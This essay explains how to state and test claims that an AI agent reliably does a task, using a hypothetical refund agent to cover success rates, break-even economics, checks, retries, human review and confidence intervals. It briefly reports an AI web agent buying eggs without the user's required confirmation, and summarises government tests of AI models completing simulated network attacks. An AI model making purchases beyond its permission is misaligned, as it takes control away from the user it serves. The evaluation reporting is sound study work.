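# How to show that an AI system reliably performs a task

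## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do a task?

Companies that sell AI systems, customers who buy them and governments that regulate them all make claims of the form "this system can do X". They usually support these claims with an evaluation, in which someone gives the system a set of tasks, checks the results and reports the share that came out right. The most common evidence is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. But "this system can do X" is an inference from the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what being capable at the task means, and that evaluators mostly leave that theory unstated. A vendor and a buyer who assume different theories can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system can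 do the job.

### The refund agent

Suppose a vendor offers an online shop an AI agent that answers refund requests sent by email. The agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order, and checks it against the shop's refund policy. It then pays the refund, declines it with a reason, or passes the request to staff. The vendor claims that the agent is "at least 99% correct".

The agent is built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. A model alone cannot open an order database or move money. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), assembles what the model reads, carries out the tool calls it writes and feeds the results back. The system consists of the model, harness, tools, settings and budget, which is the computation, time and money that the agent may use on a request. A test measures this whole system, so if the vendor later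 swaps in a cheaper model, the old results describe a system that the shop no longer has. Sunehag (2026) observes in *From Grind to Grasp* that people who say a model "knows" something sometimes mean the network alone and sometimes the whole workflow around it, and that whether the claim is true can depend on which they mean.

One concrete refund request is a test case. One run of the system on it is an attempt, and because language models usually choose their words partly at random, two attempts on the same email can end differently. A grader decides whether an attempt succeeded; it may be a program that compares the amount paid with the amount due, a person, or another model. The success rate, which researchers also write as pass@1, is the expected share of single attempts that succeed over a stated set of test cases. If requests of kind $c$ make up a share $w_c$ of the set, and a single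 attempt on that kind succeeds with probability $p_c$, the success rate is

$$R = \sum_c w_c \, p_c .$$

The shares matter as much as the probabilities. Engineers who study software reliability use the term operational profile for the mix of cases that a system will meet in use, with their frequencies. With invented figures, the refund agent might look like this in two different months:

| Kind of request | Success rate | Share of mail in May | Share of mail in January |
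| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain return | 99.8% | 80% | 50% |
| Damaged goods | 98% | 15% | 30% |
| Disputed or partial refund | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| All requests | | 99.0% overall | 97.3% overall |

The vendor's claim is just about true in May but false in January, after people return their Christmas presents, even though the agent is the same.

### Five claims in one sentence

"The agent can handle refund requests" may express any of five claims, which call for different evidence.

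On the weakest reading, the agent has handled a request correctly at least once. One recorded success establishes this if the grader got it right, and later failures don't change it. The claim is refuted only if the success was not real, for instance because a member of staff had quietly corrected the refund amount. One correct refund is of little use to a shop, but a single success can be very valuable in a task such as proving a theorem, because a correct proof stays correct even if the next hundred runs produce nothing. For example, Sunehag cites OpenAI's report of September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents, writing about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 88 hours, had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

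One success does little to show that an AI system can do a task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. This model could write any reply that a good agent could. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token reply is about 1 in $10^{47}$. A correct reply to a refund request is therefore very unlikely but possible, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that the model can answer refund requests.

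The vendor's "99% correct" sounds more like a claim about an average. It means that if the system tries each email the shop receives once, it will get at least 99% of them right on average. The right kind of evidence is a random sample of those emails, with one attempt at each. If the sample contains more failures than bad luck would plausibly produce at a true success rate of 99%, that counts against the claim.

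An average success rate doesn't show which requests an agent fails on. Suppose that two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first always fails on requests about purchases made by gift card, which are a tenth of the mail, and never fails on anything else. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish such agents, although the difference determines how a business can use them. The shop could send gift-card requests to its staff and leave the rest to the first agent. It couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent, because that agent is equally likely to fail on every kind of request.

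Saying that an agent gets refunds right nearly every time adds the claim that if it is given the same email again, it will succeed again. Testing this takes many fresh attempts at each of a set of emails. The gift-card agent succeeds every time on nine-tenths of the mail, but the erratic agent does badly on every email, since its chance of handling one correctly five times in a row is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. A few failures on repeats of an email are enough to refute the claim for that email. In tests of 14 real models on two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, while their combined measure of reliability, which includes consistency across runs, improved only modestly. They published in February 2026, so the comparison doesn't include the newest models.

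Another claim is that the agent can handle the whole range of cases. A random sample is poor evidence for this because it contains few rare cases, if any. If one email in 500 concerns a parcel that the courier lost on its way back, a sample of 200 emails has a 67% chance of containing no such request. The tester therefore has to look for each kind of request deliberately. The claim is false if the agent keeps failing on even one kind, however rare, but a single failed email isn't enough to refute it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in extracting the answer as ordinary reasons why a model may fail a single item. A failure starts to look like a gap in capability when the model fails similar cases too.

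Finally, someone may mean that the agent could handle refunds if its owner set it up well, for example with clearer instructions or access to the order database. A high success rate under any one setup establishes this. Refuting it is much harder, because a failure is evidence against only the setup tested, and nobody can test them all. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the search for a setup that brings out a system's best performance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model, which prompting or direct intervention on its internal states can bring out, from capabilities that are absent, which the model can acquire only through further training.

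### Competence and performance

When an agent fails a test, its vendor will often claim that the agent can do the task and that something about the test setup got in the way. Sometimes this is true. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction and had attributed machine failures to missing competence when differences in input, hardware or permitted answers could explain them.

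If nobody could test the distinction, it could be used to excuse any failure. Two of Firestone's cases show how to test it by removing a possible obstacle and checking whether the failure remains. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor motor control. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, which they could watch without needing motor control. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects at rest, so they did have the knowledge. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but they also have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that the competence was missing. By the same standard, a vendor who blames poor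 instructions for a failed refund test should give the shop another test with better instructions.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) classes capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. To measure the refund agent's capability in the same way, a tester would vary a feature that makes requests harder, such as the number of items in the order or the number of policy clauses that apply, and record how the probability of success falls. The tester could use the resulting curve to predict performance on orders larger than any in the test, which an average score does not allow. This method requires knowing which features make a task hard for the system, and Voudouris and colleagues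 concede that no mature theory identifies them.

They also hold that a disposition needs a causal basis in the system. By contrast, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) holds that talk of capabilities is worth having if it helps people describe and predict what models do, whether or not a real inner trait corresponds to it. The vendor's claim is about what happens to emails, so the vendor can make it without taking a side.

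### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin offer the most developed account of the word "can" as applied to models. They start from a view they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions (a prompt and a way of sampling its output). They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, without adding the numbers. Similarly, if 97% of the refund requests in a test are valid, an agent that approves every request scores 97% without ever applying the policy.

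So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is trying to do X. "Trying" does not imply a will here. A model counts as trying to do X if aiming at X best explains its output. They propose a behavioural check for this. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. Under a 30-day policy, moving the purchase date from 20 days ago to 60 should turn an approval into a refusal, but a friendlier greeting should not change the decision. The agent that approves everything fails this check because it still approves when the date changes. An evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task and measures how reliably the rest succeed.

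Counting only attempts is a sensible way to measure competence, but it is risky to advertise a product with the result. Suppose the agent answers 1,000 emails, 100 of its replies are holding messages that never address the request, and 891 of the other 900 are right. Then 99% of the outputs that count as attempts in Harding and Sharadin's sense succeeded, but only 89.1% of the shop's emails got a right answer. Harding and Sharadin warn against basing ability claims on a narrow set of cases in which the model attempted the task, and suggest also reporting how often it does so.

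A well-known objection to the conditional account is that it can credit a model with an ability the model lacks. If developers train a model so thoroughly against producing hate speech that no prompt will ever make it try, the training seems to have removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case it would still have the ability on this account. Chisholm and Lehrer raised the same objection to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s, pointing out that a person may be unable even to try.

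Harding and Sharadin reply with a requirement borrowed from the philosopher Mandelkern and his colleagues. A model can do X only if some action is practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would typically do X. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce text that carries out the action. The thoroughly trained model then lacks the ability, because it is not at all likely to write anything that leads to X. This solves the problem, but probability comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how unlikely an action can be and still count as available.

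The shop can avoid that decision by asking what the whole system can do. If the harness blocks every payment above €200, the system cannot pay a €300 refund, even if the model inside calculates it correctly. Harding and Sharadin treat a flawless content filter similarly, saying that the model keeps its general ability but lacks it as deployed.

### What the claim has to state

No test result can refute the claim "the agent can handle refund requests", because it doesn't specify the task, the range of cases, the success rate or the budget. The vendor can fill in these details after a failure to excuse it. If the agent writes courteous replies but pays the wrong sums, the vendor can say that handling a request meant replying to it. If it fails on emails in French, the vendor can say that the claim was about English. The vendor can likewise excuse thirty failures in a thousand by saying that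 "can" never meant "always", and failure on a budget of ten cents per request by saying that the agent would have succeeded on a dollar.

When people say that an AI system can do a task, the detail they most easily overlook is the criterion of success. Rabanser and colleagues recount how a newspaper columnist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought some for $31.43 without the user's confirmation, even though OpenAI's safeguard required it. A grader that checked only whether the agent had found eggs would have recorded a success.

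Formal definitions of capability have slots for most of these items. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, a capability is present in a model $M$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau ,$$

where $Q$ is the range of queries with their frequencies, $P$ the range of prompts, $m$ the measure of success and $\tau$ the bar; the result must also hold up under small rewordings. Budget is missing from the formula. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes it: given a fixed allowance of computation, a problem counts as within a model's capability only if the probability of solving it reaches a set threshold, which keeps lucky guesses out. Leaving the budget open can even reverse a comparison, since, as Sunehag notes of chess engines, one system may play better with little computation while another gains more from a larger allowance.

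Of all this, "at least 99% correct" supplies only the rate, and how high the rate ought to be depends on what mistakes cost the shop. The rest takes some decisions. Referral to staff must count as correct only where the policy calls for it, or an agent that refers everything would never be wrong. Holding messages count as failures. The cases come from the shop's own mail, January included. If the shop also cares about disputed refunds in particular, it needs a separate rate for them, because an overall 99% leaves room for the agent to get one in ten of them wrong. With those points settled, the vendor's claim becomes one that a test can count against:

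> The refund agent answers refund requests in English sent to this shop. Its model, harness, instructions and tools are fixed as of 1 October. It works without human help, takes at most two minutes per request and costs at most ten cents per request. On requests drawn at random from the shop's mail of the past twelve months, at least 99% of single attempts succeed. An attempt succeeds if the agent pays the exact sum due, declines the request or refers it, as the shop's written policy requires, tells the customer correctly what it has done, and changes no other order or payment. On disputed and partial refunds taken separately, at least 95% of single attempts succeed by the same criterion.

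## What share of attempts has to succeed?

A test can show whether the refund agent gets 99% of its replies right, but whether 99% is high enough depends on how much a right reply is worth to the shop, how much a wrong one costs, and how many wrong replies someone catches in time. All the shop's figures below are invented.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a correct reply saves the shop 5 dollars, because no member of staff has to write it, and a wrong one costs 100 dollars in overpayments, complaints and repairs. If a share $p$ of the agent's replies is correct, the shop gains on average

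$$5p - 100(1-p)$$

dollars per email, compared with leaving the mail to staff. The gain is zero at $p = 100/105$, or 95.2%. In general, if a success is worth $V$ and a failure costs $C$, the break-even rate is $C/(C+V)$. An agent that is 99% correct earns the shop 3.95 dollars per email, so the vendor's claim, if true, is more than good enough.

An agent whose overall success rate is above break-even may still be doing some work it should leave to others. The agent described earlier gets only 90% of disputed refunds right, so it loses an average of 5.50 dollars on each. In January, when disputed refunds make up a fifth of the mail, the agent earns about 2.17 dollars per email if it answers everything. If staff take the disputed refunds, the agent's average across all emails, including those staff handle, rises to 3.27 dollars.

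So far the calculation has assumed that staff never make mistakes. If they get 97% of requests right and their mistakes also cost 100 dollars, the agent breaks even at 97/105, or 92.4%. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar threshold for choosing between an agent and a chat tool. The agent's required reliability equals the chat tool's, plus the cost of any extra time and friction divided by the average cost of a failure. If the agent saves time, that extra cost is negative, and the agent can be less reliable than the chat tool. The saving matters less when failures cost more. If each mistake cost the shop 10,000 dollars, the agent would have to get 96.95% of requests right, almost the same as the staff's 97%.

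### Checking replies before they go out

Now suppose the shop checks every reply before sending it. The check costs 1 dollar, catches 90% of the wrong replies and sends those emails to staff, who answer them as they would have done without the agent. A tenth of the errors still get through at 100 dollars each, so the agent breaks even when

$$5p - 1 - 10(1-p) = 0 ,$$

which gives $p = 11/15$, or 73.3%. The shop can therefore make money with an agent that gets a quarter of its replies wrong. False alarms raise the bar a little: if the check also stops a tenth of the correct replies, the break-even rate is 75.9%.

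If the agent really is 99% correct, the same check loses money, because it costs a dollar per email and prevents only 90 cents of losses. It pays for itself only while the agent's success rate is below 98.9%. The shop would want the check in January but not in May.

How much a check helps also depends on how bad the errors are. If the check costs $c$ and misses a share $m$ of the errors, the break-even rate is $(c + mC)/(V + mC)$. For the 1-dollar check this gives:

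| Cost of a wrong reply | No check | Check catches 90% of errors | Check catches every error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 dollars | 80% | 42.9% | 20% |
| 100 dollars | 95.2% | 73.3% | 20% |
| 10,000 dollars | 99.95% | 99.6% | 20% |

When errors do great harm, a check that misses a tenth of them hardly lowers the success rate a system needs. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent deciding whether to rely on something it stored earlier. If the check is imperfect and a failure would do enough harm, the agent should not use the stored item even after the check has confirmed it. A perfect check removes this limit, and the agent then only has to consider whether the check is worth the effort.

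The refund check is cheap because the shop's written policy determines the right amount. If each check cost 5 dollars, as much as a correct reply saves, the shop would gain nothing even from a flawless agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that such expensive checks will become common, because automation gets cheaper as computing does, while checking gets more expensive where it needs scarce experts or where faults take a long time to show. Its model predicts that firms will often respond by deploying agents without checks and letting hidden risks build up.

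### Trying again

Running the agent several times on the same email helps only if there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 99.8%. But the shop can send only one reply, and if it picks one of the five at random, the chance that it is right is still 70%. Retries work best for mathematical proofs in a formal language, because a program can check every step.

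Agreement between attempts can be a weak sign of success. If the agent only has to approve or decline, and the shop follows the majority of five attempts, the success rate rises from 70% to about 84%. But on emails that the agent gets wrong more than half the time, voting makes errors even more likely.

The 90% check is a better sign, but retrying with it can also do harm. With one attempt per email, 73% of the 70% agent's replies pass the check, and 3% of all emails receive a wrong answer. If the shop instead reruns the agent until a reply passes, every email gets an automatic answer, 4.1% of the answers are wrong, and the shop's loss grows from 50 to 68 cents per email. For a 90% agent, the same policy raises the gain from $2.50 to $2.75 per email. Retrying increases the checked agent's existing gain or loss but doesn't change the break-even success rate of 73.3%.

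These figures assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If an agent always fails on gift-card purchases, retries only give the check more chances to miss an error. If the check misses 10% of errors at random, the chance that a wrong reply gets through rises from 10% after one attempt to 41% within five. Failed retries also cost money. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites results from the APEX-Agents benchmark in which failed or timed-out runs could cost as much as successful ones. The shop should therefore hand an email to staff after two or three rejected replies. It must also hold back the payment until a reply has passed the check, because another attempt won't bring the money back.

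### Passing doubtful cases to a person

An agent can be useful at a lower overall success rate if it can identify its doubtful answers. Suppose two agents would each answer 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, and each passes 200 emails to staff. The first agent's 200 include 95 of its 100 errors. It answers the other 800 with 5 mistakes, so its coverage, the share of cases it handles alone, is 80%, and its error rate on those cases is 0.6%. The second agent picks its 200 at random, which removes only 20 errors and leaves an error rate of 10%. Both agents' 90% success rate is below break-even, but on the thousand emails the first earns the shop 3,475 dollars, while the second loses 4,400.

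*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of this kind between systems that were almost equally accurate alone. It tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its verdict, and a rule sent the less confident verdicts to human review. Alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Sonnet 5 was 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. A target of 76% is low for medical work, so these figures are more useful for comparing the two systems than for judging whether a hospital should use either.

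The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h ,$$

where $c$ is the coverage, $a$ the success rate on the cases that the agent keeps, and $a_h$ the success rate of people on the rest. The careful refund agent has $c = 0.8$ and $a = 0.994$. For the shop to answer 99% of all its mail correctly, staff must get 97.5% of the referred emails right. That may be harder than it sounds, because, as Chatrath and colleagues point out, the cases that a selective rule sends to people may be harder than average. They also insist on choosing the confidence threshold with one set of cases and testing it on another, since a threshold tuned to particular cases can look better on them than it will on new ones.

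All this depends on the agent reporting lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the reliability study described earlier, reports that on one of the two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A shop with such an agent would do better to refer emails by type rather than by the agent's confidence, starting with disputed refunds.

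### When one success is enough

For a dangerous task, even a low success rate can be alarming. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished the attack before, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts.

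An attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, and may lose little when it fails. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. So three successes, or even one, are enough to show that the model can carry out the attack. They are weaker evidence that it could do so on a defended network, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert the security team and cause the next one to fail. AISI said that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

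Later models did much better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved a harder simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The simulated network had stronger security controls, and AISI had not deliberately planted a route into it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, because an infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

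Even 23 successes out of 23 don't show that these models reliably break into networks, because every attempt was on the same simulated network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and given them more access at the start than it intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

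The success rate still matters for a dangerous task, because it determines how many attempts an attacker has to pay for. Mathur puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor. The security firm Irregular therefore publishes average success rates. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 59% on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other evaluators track progress at intermediate success rates, such as the 50% and 80% at which the research non-profit METR compares models, but these rates are not recommendations about when to use a system.

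### Human error and rare disasters

Many buyers would be content with an agent that does the job as well as their staff. To use that standard, the shop has to measure how often its staff are wrong. It can give the staff and the agent the same emails and have a grader apply the same criterion of success to every reply without knowing who wrote it. People who have to answer forty emails an hour will make more mistakes than people with time to look everything up twice, so if the shop wants to know whether the agent could replace its staff, it should test the staff at their normal pace.

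An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a clerk's even if both make them equally often. A clerk who misreads the policy mishandles only the emails on one desk, and a colleague may notice, whereas a fault in the agent can recur in every email of a certain kind until somebody finds it. Suppose an agent's mistake therefore costs 300 dollars and a clerk's costs 100. If staff succeed on 97% of emails, the agent then has to succeed on 97.4%.

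Safety engineers set separate limits for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This target can't be compared with "99% correct", because it is measured per hour instead of per attempt and covers only catastrophic errors. But the shop can also set a separate limit for its worst errors. Suppose one possible error, such as sending the whole customer list to a stranger, would cost a million dollars. If it happened once in 100,000 emails, it would cost an average of 10 dollars per email, more than the 3.95 dollars that a 99% agent earns. The agent would make money only if the error happened less than once in about 250,000 emails.

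Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on severe failures, in addition to the required success rate. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes CCPO, a method that looks for the cheapest setup that meets both a reliability threshold and a bound on catastrophic failures. It can therefore reject a setup that has a good average but exceeds the bound on catastrophic failures.

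Testing alone could hardly establish a failure rate of one in 250,000, let alone one in a billion, because it would take too many trials. It is easier to make the failure impossible, for example by building a harness that never gives the agent access to the customer list. Engineers can also combine safeguards. If three safeguards each fail independently once in a thousand times, all three fail together once in a billion times. Three copies of the same language model would not achieve this, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

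### Are near-perfect rates a fair demand?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stops mattering that its remaining failures are unpredictable. They doubt that agents built on language models are improving fast enough to get there, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They think it would be wrong to extrapolate their own reliability scores along a straight line, which would reach 100% in three years. They accept lower accuracy for tools whose output a person reviews.

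People often fall short of 99.9% too, so requiring it of an AI system can lead to more errors. If the shop's staff get 97% of replies right and the shop rejects an agent that gets 98.5% right, its customers receive 30 wrong replies per thousand instead of 15.

The disagreement arises largely from comparing the agent with different alternatives. At 10,000 dollars per mistake and with no check on the agent's work, the break-even rate against staff who never err was 99.95%, which is within the range that Rabanser and colleagues ask for. Against staff who get 97% right, and whose mistakes cost the same, the break-even rate was 96.95%. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a demand for 99.9%. The demand is reasonable where the job is already done almost perfectly, as in aviation, where the job doesn't have to be done at all, or where an agent's failures do much more damage than a person's.

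### Do ambiguous instructions limit the rate?

Suppose the shop's policy doesn't cover opened software, one request in ten concerns it, and managers approve half of these requests more or less at random. If the grader compares the agent's decision with the on-duty manager's, even an ideal agent will get half of these requests wrong, so its success rate cannot exceed 95%.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, generalises this thought and claims that every task has a "reliability ceiling" that no model can exceed. The ceiling is

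$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} ,$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right output $Y$ before anyone sees the input $X$, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. It is tempting to read $R^*$ as the highest possible success rate, but it is a share of uncertainty. If managers approve half of all requests in the example above, $R^*$ is 90%, although the agent can reach 95%. The two can be much further apart. Imagine a shop where 97% of requests are valid and the emails contain no clue about which ones. Then $R^*$ is zero, but an agent that approves everything is right 97% of the time.

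Majumdar also derives a lower bound on the failure rate itself, but notes that it is trivial for tasks with little uncertainty about the right output. For a yes-or-no refund decision, the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't rule out any failure rate. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe $R^*$ directly and offers benchmark scores as indirect evidence. The best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near the top. Ambiguity could explain the difference, but so could disagreement among graders about what good writing is.

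The more useful part of the paper is its distinction between uncertainty that more information would remove and uncertainty that no information can. More information would remove most of the shop's ambiguity. The shop can add a rule on opened software to the policy, or let the agent ask a customer which of two orders an email refers to. To find out whether ambiguity explains a particular failure, it can have two staff members separately decide how to handle the same email. If both reach the same answer from the policy and the agent doesn't, the vendor can't easily blame the instructions.

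Some requests will remain matters of judgement, such as a refund out of goodwill to an old customer. Majumdar recommends leaving these to people. If the policy tells the agent to refer such requests to staff, then referral is the correct reply, and ambiguity lowers the coverage instead of limiting the success rate. This is cheaper for the shop, which forgoes a saving of 5 dollars when the agent refers a request but loses 47.50 dollars on average when the agent makes a guess that has an even chance of being wrong.

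## How many trials does a claimed success rate need?

Once the shop has settled on 99%, it has to decide how many emails to test. A test can make luck an implausible explanation of the result, but it can't reveal the agent's true success rate, because chance affects how well the agent does on the emails tested. The calculations below assume that the grader judges every reply correctly.

### A test without failures

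Suppose the shop draws $n$ emails at random from its mail and the agent answers every one correctly. If the agent's true success rate is $r$, this happens with probability $r^n$. An agent that is right only 98% of the time would answer 100 emails without a mistake in 13% of tests, so 100 correct answers in a row are weak evidence for a claimed success rate of 99%.

By convention, a test supports a claimed rate at 95% confidence if an agent at or below that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. For a clean run this means

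$$r^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r} .$$

The same reasoning, with the probability of at most one or two failures in place of $r^n$, gives the size of a test that allows some mistakes:

| Claimed success rate | Emails needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
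| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

To support a high claimed success rate $r$, a system must handle about $3/(1-r)$ emails without a failure, so each extra nine in the rate (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes the test ten times as long. The statistics package *evalstats*, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

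The vendor also promised 95% success on disputed and partial refunds. To show this, the system has to handle 59 such emails without a failure. A random sample of 299 emails from May would include only about 15 of them, so the shop has to add more and leave the extra ones out when it calculates the overall rate.

A good agent can easily fail a test this strict. At its May rate of 99.04%, the refund agent has a 6% chance of answering 299 emails without a mistake. An agent with a true rate of 99.5% has a 22% chance. To give the 99.5% agent about an 80% chance of passing, the shop needs a test of roughly 1,940 emails that allows up to 12 failures. A vendor who wants to prove a 99% success rate therefore needs either an agent that is clearly better than 99% or a very long test.

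Passing at 95% confidence also doesn't mean the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Suppose vendors offer the shop 100 agents, of which 95 succeed on 98.5% of emails and five succeed on 99.9%. On average, about one of the 95 and nearly four of the five will pass the 299-email test, so more than a fifth of the agents that pass don't meet the claim.

### Confidence intervals near 100%

Evaluators usually report a confidence interval, a range of true rates that the result leaves plausible. A method for making 95% intervals is sound if the interval contains the true rate in 95% of tests. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ cases, the textbook interval is

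$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

Error bars for a success rate can rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this approach for language models when most published scores had no error bars.

The formula breaks down near 100% because it estimates the noise from the failures in the sample. If there are none, the estimated noise is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, whether the agent answered 299 emails or three. The alternatives give more sensible ranges:

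| Method | 299 of 299 correct | 298 of 299 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 99.01% to 100.32% |
| Wilson | 98.73% to 100% | 98.13% to 99.94% |
| Exact | 98.77% to 100% | 98.15% to 99.99% |

With one failure, the normal interval extends above 100%, which is absurd but harmless. Its lower end is a bigger problem because it seems to confirm the vendor's claimed 99% success rate, even though a test with one failure would need 473 emails to do that.

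The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the noise from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every true rate $\theta$ for which

$$|\hat p - \theta| \le 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\theta\,(1-\theta)}{n}} .$$

A true rate of 99% would produce some noise even if the sample contained no failures, so the interval never shrinks to a single point. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly. The zero-failure rule is a one-sided version of it. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for the rate being above the range, so its lower end reaches 99% only after 368 emails without a failure. The shop doesn't mind if the agent is better than promised, so it can allow the whole 5% for the rate being below the range, and 299 emails are enough.

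Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, used simulation to measure how often 95% intervals contain the true success rate. They drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and generated many test results for each. With 100 cases, the normal approximation's intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, since the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary.

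Coverage near the top of the scale is worse than their average. At a true rate of 99%, a sample of 100 contains no failures 37% of the time, and each of those samples produces an interval that excludes the true rate. The "95%" interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. Miller's formula works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions and middling scores, but for highly reliable systems it needs many failures, not just many trials, and 1,000 emails at a 99% success rate yield only about ten failures.

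### Repeats and new cases

The vendor might run the agent ten times on each of 30 emails instead of collecting 300 emails. Suppose the agent always fails when a customer paid by bank transfer, which is one email in 50, and never fails otherwise. Its success rate is 98%. A random sample of 30 emails has a 55% chance of including no bank transfers, in which case the agent passes all 300 attempts. With 300 different emails, that chance is 0.2%. For the zero-failure rule, $n$ therefore has to be the number of cases rather than the number of attempts.

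More generally, Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. Some cases are harder than others, and the outcome on a single case varies from attempt to attempt. With $T$ cases and $K$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{TK} ,$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between cases and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance within a case. More attempts shrink only the second term.

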